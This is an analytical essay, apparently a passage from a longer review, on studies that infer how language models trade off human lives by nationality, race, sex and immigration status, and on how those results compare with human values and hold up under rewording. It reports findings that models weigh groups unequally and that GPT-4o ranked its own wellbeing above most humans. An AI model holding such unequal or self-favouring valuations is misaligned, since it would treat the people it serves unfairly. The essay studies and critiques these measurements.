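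For individuals, Mazeika and colleagues measured wellbeing instead of lives, using quality-adjusted life years, each equal to one year in full health. The education campaigner Malala Yousafzai ranked first of thirteen, GPT-4o itself second and "a middle-class American" third. Bernie Sanders, Beyoncé, Oprah Winfrey, the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton, Joe Biden and Paris Hilton followed. Another AI agent came tenth, ahead of Donald Trump, Elon Musk and Vladimir Putin.

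From this, Mazeika and colleagues conclude that GPT-4o is selfish and values other AIs above certain humans. The evidence for selfishness is weaker than the ranking suggests, because the plot of the underlying utilities labels the model's own wellbeing only as "You", which a system trained on human writing might take to mean an ordinary person. It is also hard to say what a year of full health would be for a language model.

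The list of individuals also shows how much a ranking depends on the alternatives. GPT-4o ranks Americans last among the eleven nationalities, but it ranks a middle-class American above most of the celebrities and politicians. These results are compatible, since only the first compares countries, but they make it harder to describe GPT-4o as simply hostile to Americans.

If GPT-4o denies such preferences when someone asks about them directly, it isn't necessarily hiding its real exchange rates. A moderate lean that appears only when the model has to print one of two letters could coexist with a sincere-sounding denial. Khan and colleagues found that GPT-4o chooses a neutral option when one is available.

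These exchange rates are a small part of the research, despite their fame. The conference version covers them in two sentences of its results summary and leaves the details to an appendix.

### Reruns on newer models

Most of what is known about exchange rates in later models comes from the pseudonymous writer Arctotherium, who ran a similar experiment for *LLM Exchange Rates, Updated* in October 2025. The online publication Pirate Wires carried the results and several sequels. None of this work is peer reviewed. Arctotherium also writes with an open political purpose, which makes an independent check of the numbers more desirable but doesn't justify rejecting them.

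The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 from Anthropic, three sizes of OpenAI's GPT-5, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, xAI's Grok 4 Fast, and the Chinese models DeepSeek V3.1, DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2. The categories covered race, nationality, religion, sex and immigration status. Arctotherium found that most models gave less weight to men, white people and agents of ICE, the American immigration enforcement agency.

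The largest racial gaps all involved white people. Claude Sonnet 4.5's choices implied that eight white lives equalled one black life and that 18 equalled one South Asian life. For Haiku 4.5, the figures were about 12.5 and 17. GPT-5 valued white people at a twentieth of the other races, which it treated almost equally. Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3.1 showed nearly the same pattern.

Differences between the sexes were smaller. Haiku 4.5 valued a man at about two-thirds of a woman, while GPT-5 Mini valued one woman as much as 4.35 men. Most of the models ranked non-binary people above both. On religion, Gemini 2.5 Flash ranked Jews first, then Muslims, atheists, Hindus, Buddhists and Christians, but the ratios were much smaller than for race. GPT-4o had also put Buddhists and Christians at the bottom.

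Immigration produced the most extreme figures. Haiku 4.5 valued the life of one undocumented immigrant as much as the lives of more than 40 native-born Americans, or of about 7,000 ICE agents. GPT-5 valued the lives of most groups of immigrants at two to three times those of native-born Americans. DeepSeek V3.1 instead valued one native-born American at 4.33 skilled immigrants or 6.5 immigrants in general. Some of these rates depend heavily on the label, since the models treated "illegal aliens" very differently from "undocumented immigrants".

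The earlier table helps interpret the 7,000. With equal slopes of 0.5 and variances that sum to 1, it would mean that Haiku practically always saves one undocumented immigrant over one ICE agent. With slopes of 0.1, Haiku would do so about 81% of the time. Both would be strong preferences, but only the first is as extreme as the 7,000 seems to suggest.

Arctotherium sorts the models into four clusters. The Claude models value some groups noticeably more than others in every category and come closest to GPT-4o. GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Kimi K2 and the two DeepSeek models value groups much more evenly, except for the ones they value least. GPT-5 Mini and GPT-5 Nano have strong preferences that differ from those of the full GPT-5. Grok 4 Fast is alone in the last cluster because it is the only model that treats races and sexes approximately equally.

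The sequels applied the method to other groups. One covered political affiliation, and its main finding was that most models value environmentalists and socialists above capitalists, and that Claude strongly favours communists (Arctotherium, 2025). The next covered sexual orientation and gender identity, and found that most models would save queer and trans people from terminal illness before straight and cisgender people (Arctotherium, 2025). A further article in December covered Israelis and Palestinians.

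Unequal rates are unlikely to be peculiar to GPT-4o, since in these runs they appear in models from several companies in two countries. Grok 4 Fast is a helpful control because its results show that the procedure doesn't produce large inequalities in every model.

The runs do not show that the models share one value system. GPT-4o's exchange rates for nationalities form a graded list, while GPT-5's rates for races are nearly equal, with one exception. DeepSeek V3.1 reverses the usual order on immigration, and GPT-5 differs from its smaller versions. The runs also use much the same method, so a flaw in the question or the formula could affect them all. Their agreement is good evidence that the procedure gives similar results on different models, but much weaker evidence that the results measure how the models value lives.

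Academic work gives some independent support, though it has mostly been about other questions. Trhlik and colleagues found exchange rates that changed with the task. Zhou and Ackerman got good fits on newer models, but those fits don't show how large the exchange rates are. Nobody seems to have published a peer-reviewed table of exchange rates between nationalities for the leading models of late 2026.

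### How to read a published rate

The raw choice shares near the claimed balance point are the most useful data to request. If a model values ten American lives the same as one Japanese life, it should split its answers about evenly between them. It should favour the Japanese person over five Americans, but twenty Americans over the Japanese person. If its preference doesn't switch near ten, the rate is wrong, no matter how well the curves fit elsewhere.

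Two more shares would show what kind of preference lies behind the exchange rate: how often the model chooses Americans over an equal number of Japanese, and how often it chooses ten people over one person of the same nationality. The first measures its preference between nationalities. If the model can't reliably choose ten over one, its answers shouldn't be turned into a ratio of lives, because the formula would divide by a number close to zero.

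Exchange rates also need intervals, because small changes in the shares have large effects on the ratio. Suppose a model picks one Japanese life over one American life in 17 of 20 answers. With a slope of 0.5, this gives a rate of about eight to one. But 17 out of 20 is compatible with a true share from about 64% to 95%, which gives rates from about two to one to about 26 to one. A real fit pools thousands of answers, so its intervals will be much narrower. People who quote the rates usually leave out the intervals, although Mazeika and colleagues state that most of their major results have bootstrap intervals, which come from resampling the data many times and repeating the analysis.

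This kind of interval accounts only for randomness in the answers. It doesn't account for the chance that different wording would give a different rate, or that the logarithm is the wrong curve.

The range of N matters most for extreme ratios. In the experiment on individuals, the plotted utilities run from 0.1 to 10 quality-adjusted life years, so the largest ratio between any two quantities is 100. Yet the scale on the chart of exchange rates runs from a hundred-thousandth to a thousand. Any rate beyond 100 to one in either direction must come from extending a curve past the plotted quantities, where no choices support it. Haiku's figure of 7,000 ICE agents is also a projection, unless the experiment compared numbers that far apart.

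Studies can also be hard to compare because they use different units. GPT-4o's best-known rates are based on deaths, while Arctotherium's later results are based on people saved from terminal illness. A difference between the two could come from the change in wording as easily as from a change in model.

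## Comparing a model's values with those of real people

In GPT-4o's answers, one Japanese life is worth ten American lives, which is peculiar only if people would answer differently. To show that a model matches no surveyed group, researchers must ask people the same questions, measure how far the model's answers are from each group's, and check whether that gap is wider than the usual gap between groups. They have done this for political opinions and general values, but not for the value of lives.

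### Measuring the gap

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues put 1,498 multiple-choice questions to nine models. The questions came from Pew Research's surveys of Americans, so the researchers already knew how the public had answered, overall and in each of 60 groups, such as Democrats or people over 65. They recorded the probability that each model gave to each answer.

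Most of these answers have an order, such as from "a great deal" to "not at all". If everyone in a group answers "a great deal", a model that answers "a fair amount" is closer to them than one that answers "not at all", but a measure that only counts matching answers would score both models the same. The researchers therefore use the Wasserstein distance, which multiplies the share of answers moved by the number of steps they move, and finds the smallest total that turns one set of answers into the other. Moving 10% of the answers by one step adds 0.1 to the distance, and moving them by two steps adds 0.2.

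On a scale with N answers, the distance W is at most N − 1, which it reaches when two groups sit at opposite ends. The similarity between two sets of answers is

similarity = 1 − W / (N − 1)

so identical answers score 1 and opposite extremes score 0. The researchers average this figure over all the questions.

Suppose a question has four answers and a model gives them probabilities of 0, 0, 0.1 and 0.9. In group A, the shares of people choosing each answer are 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. In group B, they are 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4. The easiest way to find W is to keep a running total of the shares and add up the differences between the totals.

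| Running total | Answer 1 | Answers 1–2 | Answers 1–3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Group A | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Group B | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.6 |

The model and group A differ by 0.4, 0.7 and 0.8, a total of 1.9, so their similarity is 1 − 1.9/3, or 0.37. The model and group B differ by a total of 0.9, so their similarity is 0.70. The two groups differ by a total of 1.0, so their similarity is 0.67.

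A score of 0.70 is hard to interpret without comparing it with the 0.67 between the groups. The model is slightly closer to group B than group A is, so on this question it falls within the ordinary range of human disagreement, even though it is far from group A. A model that matched no group would have to be clearly further from every group than the groups usually are from each other.

Santurkar and colleagues found that each of the 60 groups was closer to the American public as a whole than any of the nine models. Most of the models were about as similar to the public as Democrats and Republicans are to each other on climate change. Telling a model to answer as a member of a particular group brought its answers only modestly closer to that group's. The group that a model matched best changed from topic to topic, and models that were liberal overall could be conservative on religion.

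This result falls a little short of proving that the models matched no group, though people often cite it as proof. Each group is part of the public, and women make up half of it, so groups have an advantage over models when both are compared with the public. Comparing pairs of groups would be fairer, but the study reports those comparisons only for selected topics. The models are also long obsolete.

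### Comparing one respondent with a population

One of the nine models, OpenAI's text-davinci-003, typically gave more than 99% of the probability to a single answer. No large group of people is that unanimous, but one person may well answer that consistently. By this measure, a typical member of a population can be no more similar to it than a different population is. For example, a member of group B who always chooses the fourth answer, the group's most popular, has a similarity of only 0.67 to her own group, the same as group A has.

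Santurkar and colleagues checked for this by exaggerating each group's answers until nearly everyone in the group held its most common view. Text-davinci-003 then closely resembled liberals and moderates. In the example, the model's similarity to group B would rise from 0.70 to 0.97 if everyone in the group chose the fourth answer. A low score can therefore come from strange opinions or from ordinary opinions that the model gives every time. Only strange opinions would support the claim that a model's values are unlike anyone's.

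The result also depends on which output researchers measure. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) compares the probabilities behind a model's own answers with the percentages it gives when asked how a group would answer. These percentages match the shape of human opinion, so a model can estimate how Mongolians, for example, would answer even when its own answers differ from theirs.

Mohammadi, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Cultural Variations in Moral Judgments with Large Language Models*, tested models on statements such as "People in {country} believe {topic} is {judgment}" and compared the results with two international surveys. For many older or smaller models, the correlation with the survey answers was near or below zero. Google's Gemma 2 9B reached 0.44 on one survey and 0.57 on the other, and the researchers also report much better results for GPT-4o. The newer models seem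 to be better at predicting what people in different countries believe, but a model could do this with almost any values of its own.

Zhang and colleagues' comparison with the World Values Survey is still the largest recent one for values that models express themselves. They placed models and people on Schwartz's ten values and used a version of the Wasserstein distance that separates the gap between averages from the difference in spread. The gap between averages accounts for about 92% of the squared distance between models and countries. The models' answers therefore differ from people's mainly in content, and their unusual consistency adds little to the distance.

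Most models exceeded 0.484, the distance between the two most dissimilar countries. This is a strict yardstick because national averages lie close together, and many individuals must be further from their own country's average than any two national averages are from each other.

In some places Zhang and colleagues describe the models as lying at the edge of human values, and in others as lying outside them. Their table suggests that the right description depends on the model. The distances for Claude Opus 4.6 (0.608) and Claude Sonnet 4.6 (0.643) are below the 0.691 for the most unusual of the five types of people, while those for GPT-4.1 (1.027) and Gemini 2.5 Pro (1.505) are well above it.

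The strongest sign that the models are unusual may be how alike they are, since a hundred people picked from around the world would vary much more. *The One-Word Census* (2026) found the same pattern in a much simpler task, asking 105 models to name one example of a category, such as fruit. On average, 69% of the models gave the most popular answer, compared with 36% of people. Yet 92% of the models' answers also appeared in the human data. Those data came from older word lists collected with a slightly different task, so the comparison is approximate, but it shows how a set of models can be unlike any population even when each answer is ordinary.

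### Agreement on verdicts

Moral dilemmas are more comparable to the exchange rates than opinion polls are, since many involve choosing whose life to save. In the Moral Machine experiment on self-driving cars, researchers summarise the choices with an effect size for each attribute, such as being young or being in the larger group. The effect size is the chance of being spared with the attribute minus the chance without it. If people spare the larger group 75% of the time and the smaller one 25% of the time, the effect size is 0.5.

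*The Moral Machine Experiment on Large Language Models* (Takemoto, 2023) compared GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2 and Llama 2 with the human results. Like people, the models broadly favored saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but their choices tended to be more uncompromising. *Large-scale moral machine experiment on large language models* (2024) extended the comparison to many more models. Many of them showed the same two preferences, with effects above 0.5. Some models had effects about 0.3 larger than people's, and others reversed human priorities on some attributes.

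An extra 0.3 would turn a 75% preference into a 90% one. This is a real difference from the population, but it's hard to interpret for the same reason as text-davinci-003's opinions. In a population that spares the larger group 75% of the time, three-quarters of people might always spare it and the rest never do, which would make each person more decisive than the model. The reversed priorities are better evidence of unusual values, because being more decisive than the population wouldn't reverse its preferences.

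Some of the models' decisiveness also comes from how the experiments were run. *Decoding Multilingual Moral Preferences* set the temperature to zero, which makes a model give its most likely answer every time. A model with a 51% chance of choosing to save the young would then save them in every run. The researchers reasonably wanted reproducible answers, but this setting removes the information needed to compare the strength of preferences.

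In *The Pluralistic Moral Gap*, Russo, Röttger and colleagues (2025) used more ordinary cases. They took 1,618 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, along with 51,776 verdicts from commenters. They asked ten models for as many verdicts on each dilemma as commenters had given, then measured the gap between the human and model shares of "acceptable" verdicts. If 60% of commenters' verdicts and 90% of a model's are "acceptable", the gap is 0.3.

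The average gap was 0.25 for the best GPT models and 0.28 for the Claude models. Where commenters nearly all agreed, the models agreed with them. On the most divisive dilemmas, the GPT models' gap grew to about 0.34. Even the best models often settled on one verdict for these dilemmas, usually "acceptable".

Much of this trend follows from arithmetic. A respondent who always sided with the majority would have a gap of 0.05 when 95% of people agreed and 0.45 when 55% did. The dilemmas were spread fairly evenly over levels of agreement from 50% to 100%, so this respondent's average gap would be about 0.25, the same as the GPT models'. The models therefore matched the crowd no better than this respondent would, but their verdicts weren't necessarily strange.

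The models and the Reddit commenters differ more in the reasons they gave. Russo and colleagues sorted the values mentioned in the explanations into 60 categories. The models' ten most common values made up 81.6% of their mentions, while the commenters' top ten made up 35.2% of theirs. The two lists share nine values, and autonomy is first on both, but it accounted for 22.3% of the models' mentions and 5.5% of the commenters'. The models appear to share the commenters' main values but mention the others much less often. Reddit commenters aren't a representative population, and GPT-4o mini rewrote the dilemmas before the models read them, which may have removed some of the variety in the original posts.

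Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, examined whether people and models that make similar moral judgments also attribute similar motives. They gave two groups of people (125 and 742) and five models scenarios in which a doctor learns of fraudulent billing and either stays silent or reports it to the hospital, a regulator or a newspaper. The respondents rated the doctor's character and several possible motives on six-point scales.

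The table shows how much the average rating changes when the doctor reports the fraud instead of staying silent. The human figures are from the smaller group.

| | People | GPT-4o | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral character | +1.23 | +2.27 | +1.12 |
| Sense of duty | +2.55 | +3.62 | +1.74 |
| Wish to help others | −0.01 | +2.60 | +1.74 |
| Hostility or rivalry | +0.66 | −0.15 | −0.20 |

People and models both rate a doctor's character more highly when the doctor reports fraud. But people don't attribute a stronger wish to help others to the doctor, and they attribute slightly more hostility. All five models attribute a stronger wish to help, and most attribute no more hostility. DeepSeek-V3 shows this difference most clearly because its character ratings change almost the same way as people's, while the motives it attributes to the doctor are quite different.

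This pattern can't come from averaging over a varied population, because the averages themselves move differently. It is the best evidence among these studies that models and people can agree on a verdict but understand the case differently. But it comes from a single story, and many of the models' ratings were at the top of the scale. The ratings also don't show how the models reached their verdicts. People may simply judge colleagues more cynically than assistants do, because assistants learn to write polite text.

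### Values in the models' own words

All these studies use questions or categories designed for people. If a model's values had a different structure, a human questionnaire might misrepresent them. Some researchers have therefore tried to derive the categories from the models' own language. They borrow a method from personality psychology based on the assumption that people develop words for the differences that matter most to them.

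Biedma and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Human Norms*, had more than 30 models generate words for values, then grouped the words by meaning and by statistical association. This produced three broad dimensions, which they named competence, character and integrity. *Generative Psycho-Lexical Approach for Constructing Value Systems in Large Language Models*, by Ye and colleagues, identifies five: social responsibility, risk-taking, rule-following, self-competence and rationality.

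Several of these closely resemble values among Schwartz's ten. Rule-following is similar to conformity, social responsibility to benevolence and universalism, and risk-taking to stimulation. Pleasure and tradition matter a great deal to people but have no obvious counterpart in either of the models' schemes. Rationality and professional competence are prominent in those schemes but are not separate values in Schwartz's.

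This is a real difference in vocabulary, but weak evidence of a value system unlike any human one. A company would put competence, integrity and following the rules in an assistant's job description, and post-training teaches models to talk like assistants. A call-centre worker who answered questions about values during a shift might mention the same things and leave out pleasure and tradition. To rule out the assistant role as the explanation, researchers would have to put people through the same procedure, ideally with some answering in a professional role.

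The number of dimensions also depends on the method. One study found three dimensions, and another with a similar approach found five. Their schemes should have been more similar if models had one distinctive value structure that was easy to find. Models learn from overlapping text, and sometimes from each other's output, so 30 models provide much less independent evidence than 30 people would.

Neither scheme covers how many Americans a model values as much as one Japanese person. A model could value integrity and social responsibility and still have almost any exchange rate between nationalities.

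### Simulated politicians

Mazeika and colleagues collected no human answers about the value of lives, and the politicians they simulated answered questions about US policy instead. They wrote 150 policy proposals, such as abolishing the federal death penalty, and computed the models' utilities in the usual way. They then had Llama 3.3 70B answer as more than 30 politicians and party averages, including Bernie Sanders, Mitt Romney and Donald Trump.

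The researchers mapped the results using principal component analysis, which finds the directions in which the sets of utilities differ most. The main direction accounted for 74% of the variation and separated left from right. The real models clustered in a small part of the map.

Llama 3.3 70B, which simulates the politicians, also appears on the map as one of the models, so its own leanings could affect both its position and theirs. In Mohammadi and colleagues' tests, its correlations with the beliefs of people in different countries were 0.04 and −0.04, but that task differs from simulating an American senator. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that the simulator's knowledge cutoff is December 2023 and call the experiments with simulated people a proof of concept.

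Newer simulators don't seem to solve the problem. *From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (2026) had six models play 640 invented people and compared their answers with real surveys. The models were off by an average of 23 to 31 percentage points per question. GPT-6-sol, the main model in the study, was off by 31 points, slightly more than the much older GPT-4.1 mini. When GPT-6-sol's simulated groups differed on environmental questions, the difference was in the wrong direction in 49 cases and the right direction in 42.

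Famous politicians should be easier to imitate than ordinary citizens because their votes and speeches are in the training text, so the map's division between left and right may well be roughly correct. But no senator's record shows how many Nigerians the senator values as much as one American, so a model simulating a senator would have to make that number up. It would probably draw on the same associations that produced the exchange rates, which makes simulated people a particularly poor check on those rates.

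### How people value foreigners' lives

Real people would almost certainly produce unequal rates too. Kogut and Ritov (2007), in *One of Us*, found that people were especially willing to help save a single, identified victim when the victim was a compatriot. Kopczuk, Slemrod and Yitzhaki (2005), in *The Limitations of Decentralized World Redistribution*, calculated how much weight American foreign aid implicitly gives to foreigners' welfare. Unless the government expected much of the aid to be wasted, its budget was consistent with giving the welfare of a person in the poorest countries as little as 1/2000 of the weight of an American's.

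A budget reflects politics as well as values, and welfare isn't the same as lives, so we can't read the 1/2000 figure as a human exchange rate. But it suggests that people's behaviour can imply ratios far larger than GPT-4o's ten or twenty, and in the opposite direction. Valuing people unequally would therefore not be enough to distinguish GPT-4o from humans.

GPT-4o's preferences among nationalities probably run in a different direction from those of most Americans. It places Americans last among eleven nationalities, while most populations would presumably place their own country first or close to it. On race, however, some Americans show a preference similar to that of several models. In *The Motivated Use of Moral Principles*, Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues (2009) asked Americans whether it was right to sacrifice one man to save many others. Liberals were more willing to sacrifice a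 man with a stereotypically white name than one with a stereotypically black name. Conservatives were more willing to accept the deaths of innocent Iraqis than of innocent Americans. The study doesn't show how large the liberals' exchange rates would be.

The usual method might also produce surprisingly large ratios for people, because people are often insensitive to large numbers and a weak response to the number of lives inflates the ratio. A sample of quite decent people could therefore look worse than GPT-4o.

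Models also differ from people in having no home country, at least in the ordinary sense. In *The One-Word Census*, 66% of the human respondents, who were American, named the United States when asked for a country. The models named it twice in 820 answers and spread their choices over countries such as Japan, France and Canada. These answers don't measure how either group values lives, but they suggest it would be fairer to compare a model's exchange rate between American and Japanese lives with the rates of outsiders, such as Brazilians or Nigerians, as well as those of Americans and Japanese.

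### The study that nobody has run

*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* is a good template for this comparison. Its researchers ran representative surveys in five countries and gave the same prompts to 21 models. The broad cultural dimensions that usually separate countries in international surveys did not explain how the countries differed on these everyday prompts. The researchers concluded that each use requires new human data and can't rely on existing surveys. New data is even more necessary for a question as unusual as how many strangers from one country to save instead of strangers from another.

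To compare exchange rates, researchers could recruit a representative sample in each of the eleven countries and ask the questions in the wording used for the models, with each pair in both orders. The default procedure needs about 30,000 answers for a list of this size, which a thousand people in each country could supply by answering 30 questions each. Small religious or political groups would need extra respondents, since a group making up 5% of the sample would give only 1,500 answers. Half of the participants should have a "no preference" option, because that option changed GPT-4o's answers so much.

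The researchers would then fit the same curves and compare rates on a logarithmic scale, so that two to one and one to two are equally far from equality. Suppose the model equates one Japanese life with ten American lives, while an American sample equates one American life with three Japanese lives. The two rates differ by a factor of 30. If a group of Brazilians equates one Japanese life with five American lives, its rate differs from the model's by a factor of only two.

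Averaging these differences over all the nationalities would give one distance between the model and each group. Researchers should also measure the distance between each human group and its nearest neighbour, and between two random halves of the same group, because part of any measured distance is noise. The model matches no surveyed group if its distance from the nearest group is clearly larger than all of these.

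Some participants should answer several hundred questions over a few sessions, because a national average can't show whether any individual shares the model's rates. Their repeated answers would also show how decisive each person is, which the studies of opinions and dilemmas mostly leave out. Letting some participants direct real donations would also be useful, because people may favour compatriots less in a survey than when giving money.

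If the Brazilian or Nigerian sample ranked Americans last by a similar margin, GPT-4o's list would look like a view that many people outside America hold. If no group or individual came within a factor of three or four of the model, the claim that its values match no human population would have direct support for the first time.

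## Checking whether the result depends on how the question is put

Comparing GPT-4o's exchange rates with those of Brazilians or Nigerians makes sense only if the model's rates stay the same when the question is reworded. Someone who really values one Japanese life at ten American lives should do so in Korean as well as in English, and whether the options are labeled A and B or 1 and 2. These details have no bearing on what a life is worth, so a rate that depends on them is at least partly an artifact of the test.

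People's choices also shift with how the options are described, as the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman showed. Mazeika and colleagues cite this work as a reason to record preferences as probabilities. So we shouldn't expect a model's rates to be perfectly steady, and any human sample should answer the same rewordings as the model.

Some changes affect only the surface of the question, such as its spelling, its language or the letters that stand for the options. Adding a neutral answer changes what the model can express. Other changes alter the situation the model has to imagine, or describe the same people by another name. Stability under these deeper changes is more impressive, but if the result does change, its defenders can more easily reply that the new situation poses a different question. That reply weakens the original claim, because a model that values some lives ten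 times as much as others should do so in both situations.

### Translations, typos and computer code

Mazeika and colleagues mainly tested superficial changes to the questions, using GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o-mini. They translated the questions and outcomes from English into Arabic, Chinese, French, Korean, Russian and Spanish. They altered capital letters, punctuation and spacing, and added typing errors. They also replaced the labels A and B with Red and Blue, Alpha and Beta, or numbers, and tried other phrasings, such as "Which of these choices would you select?"

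The researchers also placed the choice after a long stretch of unrelated text from SWE-bench, a test in which models fix bugs in real software. They added the text in ten steps, tracked the utilities of seven outcomes, and report minimal drift. For GPT-4o-mini, the trend lines had slopes between −0.06 and 0.07, on a utility scale that runs from about −3 to 3. If those slopes are per step, the steepest adds up to about 0.6 over the whole series. A shift of that size would hardly affect the choice between a mug and a horse, but in one country's curve it would more than triple an exchange rate if the curve had a slope of 0.5.

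The researchers compared two versions of the question by correlating the utilities that all the outcomes received under each. A correlation of 1 means the two sets of utilities lie on a straight line when plotted against each other, and a correlation near zero means they are unrelated. The researchers describe the correlations as high throughout and contrast them with those of randomly generated utilities.

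Random utilities are an easy standard to beat, since almost any way of asking will show that a model prefers a cure for cancer to a coffee mug. The simulated politicians in the same study are a more informative comparison. The utilities of the simulated Bernie Sanders and Donald Trump had a correlation of only 0.13. The correlation between Sanders and his ally Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was 0.98, so even the utilities of two different simulated people can be almost perfectly correlated.

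A high correlation over a whole list is also very weak evidence about any one exchange rate. An invented example combines eleven countries with ten quantities of lives, which are evenly spaced on a logarithmic scale from 1 to 10,000. Every country's curve has a slope of 0.5, and the countries are evenly spaced so that one life from the top country is worth 20 from the bottom one. The table shows how well the original utilities would correlate with those from a reworded question that changed the rate drastically.

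| Effect of the rewording on the 20-to-one rate | Correlation with the original utilities |
|---|---|
| All countries become equal | 0.95 |
| The rate rises to 400 to one because every slope halves | 0.97 |
| The order of the countries reverses | 0.81 |

The correlations stay high because most of the variation in the list comes from the number of lives, and more lives rank higher under every version of the question. A list that also included mugs and asteroid strikes would produce even higher correlations. The example question in these checks is a choice between saving OpenAI's model weights and saving a child from terminal illness, and the description of the checks does not mention the list of nationalities.

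The checks are good evidence that GPT-4o's broad ranking doesn't depend on English, tidy punctuation or the letter A, but they barely test the ten-to-one rate. To test it, researchers would have to ask the nationality questions in Korean, refit the curves and see whether the rate was still about ten.

### A neutral answer

Khan and colleagues tested the nationality comparisons themselves. They kept the reference to "observations about the state of the world" and the closing question, but replaced the two answer letters with a numbered scale from "Strongly prefer Option A" to "Strongly prefer Option B". Each option was to save the life of a person from one of the eleven countries. They asked about every pair in both orders, for a total of 110 questions, and repeated each question three times at the original study's temperature.

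They then converted the answers to a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged them for each country. On the five-point scale, every country scored exactly 0.50 because GPT-4o always chose "No preference" when it could. The four-point scale differed only in having no midpoint, so removing the midpoint caused the unequal scores it gave.

Khan and colleagues say this shows how an evaluator could manipulate a result by choosing which answers to offer. They conclude that a model largely constructs its answers in response to the format, and that the nationality rates are poor evidence of a deep bias.

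The first half of that conclusion is well supported for the questions Khan and colleagues asked. But every question compared one person with one other person, so the answers don't show how GPT-4o responds to the number of lives and can't be converted into an exchange rate. Khan and colleagues say in a footnote that they averaged ratings, whereas the original study fitted utility curves.

GPT-4o's "No preference" answer is also ambiguous. It might express the view that all lives count equally, or the model might have learned in post-training to avoid comparing nationalities. Asking about unequal numbers of people would help distinguish these explanations. Someone who values lives equally has no preference between saving one Japanese person and one American, but would save ten Americans over one Japanese person. If GPT-4o still answered "No preference" in the second case, it would be declining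 to make the comparison.

The simplest check would be to have the model choose between one American and ten Americans, with "No preference" available as the midpoint. If it picked the ten, and chose "No preference" only when the numbers were equal, we could accept its neutrality as real. Neither study reports such a test.

The other experiments by Khan and colleagues suggest that fragile answers are common, though not universal. They gave five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 180 questions from international opinion surveys. They reversed the order of the answer options, or asked for the full text of an answer instead of its number. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the standard deviation between different countries' answers, which was 0.114 on a scale from 0 to 1.

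They also had the models compare job applicants' cover letters that GPT-4o had rewritten in contrasting cultural tones, such as individualist and collectivist. The instructions cast the model as a hiring manager, a career coach or a job applicant. The role had a large effect (0.367) on preferences between long-term and short-term outlooks, but its effect on preferences between indulgence and restraint (0.064) was too small to distinguish from chance. Because sensitivity varies so much between topics, neither the fragility of survey answers nor the stability of the 500 outcomes proves whether the nationality rates are fragile.

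### Welcome news or a choice

Nothing in the original prompt indicates that the model can save anyone. In a public discussion of the study, a critic who had rerun its code argued that a model could interpret the question of which "state of the world" it prefers as asking which piece of news would be more welcome, rather than whom to save.

Someone who values all lives equally could still welcome the news that 1,000 people in Nigeria have been saved from terminal illness more than the same news about 1,000 people in the United States. Neither report implies that the other group died. The American patients might well have received good treatment anyway, while the Nigerian report might be a sign that better hospitals are treating people who used to go without care.

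This reasoning would produce roughly the order of GPT-4o's list, but it explains the gap between Japan and the United States less well, since patients in both countries can expect advanced care.

The critic used malaria to make the problem more obvious. A report that 1,000 people have been saved from malaria also implies that at least 1,000 people had it, which would be alarming in a country where the disease is rare. The background facts that a report implies can therefore affect how good the news is, regardless of the value of the people in it.

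Mantas Mazeika, the study's first author, replied that the wording was deliberate. He said the model was supposed to evaluate what hearing each piece of news implied about the state of the world, relative to an assumed baseline, and that the two options were not meant to be mutually exclusive. He added that malaria was a misleading comparison because people die of terminal illness everywhere, so learning that 1,000 people in some country are terminally ill implies nothing unusual.

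This answers the part of the objection about how common the illness is, but not the part about treatment, since a patient's chances without the rescue still differ between countries. If the options don't exclude each other, the study's description also overstates the result. Mazeika and colleagues write that GPT-4o is "willing to trade off" about ten American lives for one Japanese life, but a listener can prefer one piece of news to another without giving anything up, as a trade would require.

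Mazeika also argued that the problem might not arise in the experiment on terminal illness, because its question describes people "who would otherwise die". The phrase would help a good deal, since it makes clear that patients in every country would die without the rescue. But the critic pointed out that only one of the two versions of this question in the released code includes the phrase, and that the file that draws the published chart of nationalities loads data from the other version. If so, the clearer wording played no part in the famous result.

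The critic also wrote a version of the question that said the options were mutually exclusive, and reported that the gaps between countries shrank dramatically. Mazeika thought the critic had misunderstood parts of the study, and the two did not reach agreement.

A rerun by one person, without peer review, is weak evidence on its own, but its result is in the direction the objection predicts. It is also easy to check, because Mazeika and colleagues have released their code and data. If independent researchers found the same, GPT-4o's large rates would mostly reflect how it ranks reports of rescues, and to a lesser extent whom it would save.

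The critic also traced the chart to the measure of people saved from terminal illness, whereas Arctotherium says the 20-to-one rate came from the measure of deaths. If the critic is right and both mean the same chart, the chart is easier to compare with Arctotherium's later runs.

### Two names for the same people

Arctotherium's runs on newer models include a test of wording that doesn't depend on how anyone reads the question. The list of groups contained both "undocumented immigrants" and "illegal aliens", which in American usage are a sympathetic and a hostile name for almost exactly the same people.

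Claude Haiku 4.5 ranked "undocumented immigrants" first. It valued them more than three times as much as immigrants in general, four times as much as legal immigrants and almost seven times as much as skilled immigrants. But it ranked "illegal aliens" second from the bottom, above only ICE agents.

The published figures also give a rough size for the gap between the two names. To Haiku, one undocumented immigrant is worth more than 40 native-born Americans, and a native-born American is worth more than an illegal alien, so one undocumented immigrant must be worth more than 40 illegal aliens. Haiku would also save one illegal alien over 100 ICE agents, and it values one undocumented immigrant the same as about 7,000 agents, so one undocumented immigrant must be worth less than 70 illegal aliens. If its rates can be chained this way, Haiku values these people between 40 and 70 times more highly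 when they are called undocumented immigrants than when they are called illegal aliens.

GPT-5 shows a smaller gap. It values an illegal alien at about three ICE agents and a legal immigrant at about 33, and it treats all the immigrants on the list except illegal aliens as roughly equal. Changing the name therefore changes the value by a factor of about eleven.

In both models, these people rank above native-born Americans under one name and below them under the other. GPT-5 values undocumented immigrants two to three times as much as native-born Americans, but illegal aliens only about a fifth or a quarter as much. Someone who quoted only one of these results could accuse GPT-5 of favouring immigrants without papers over citizens, or of the opposite.

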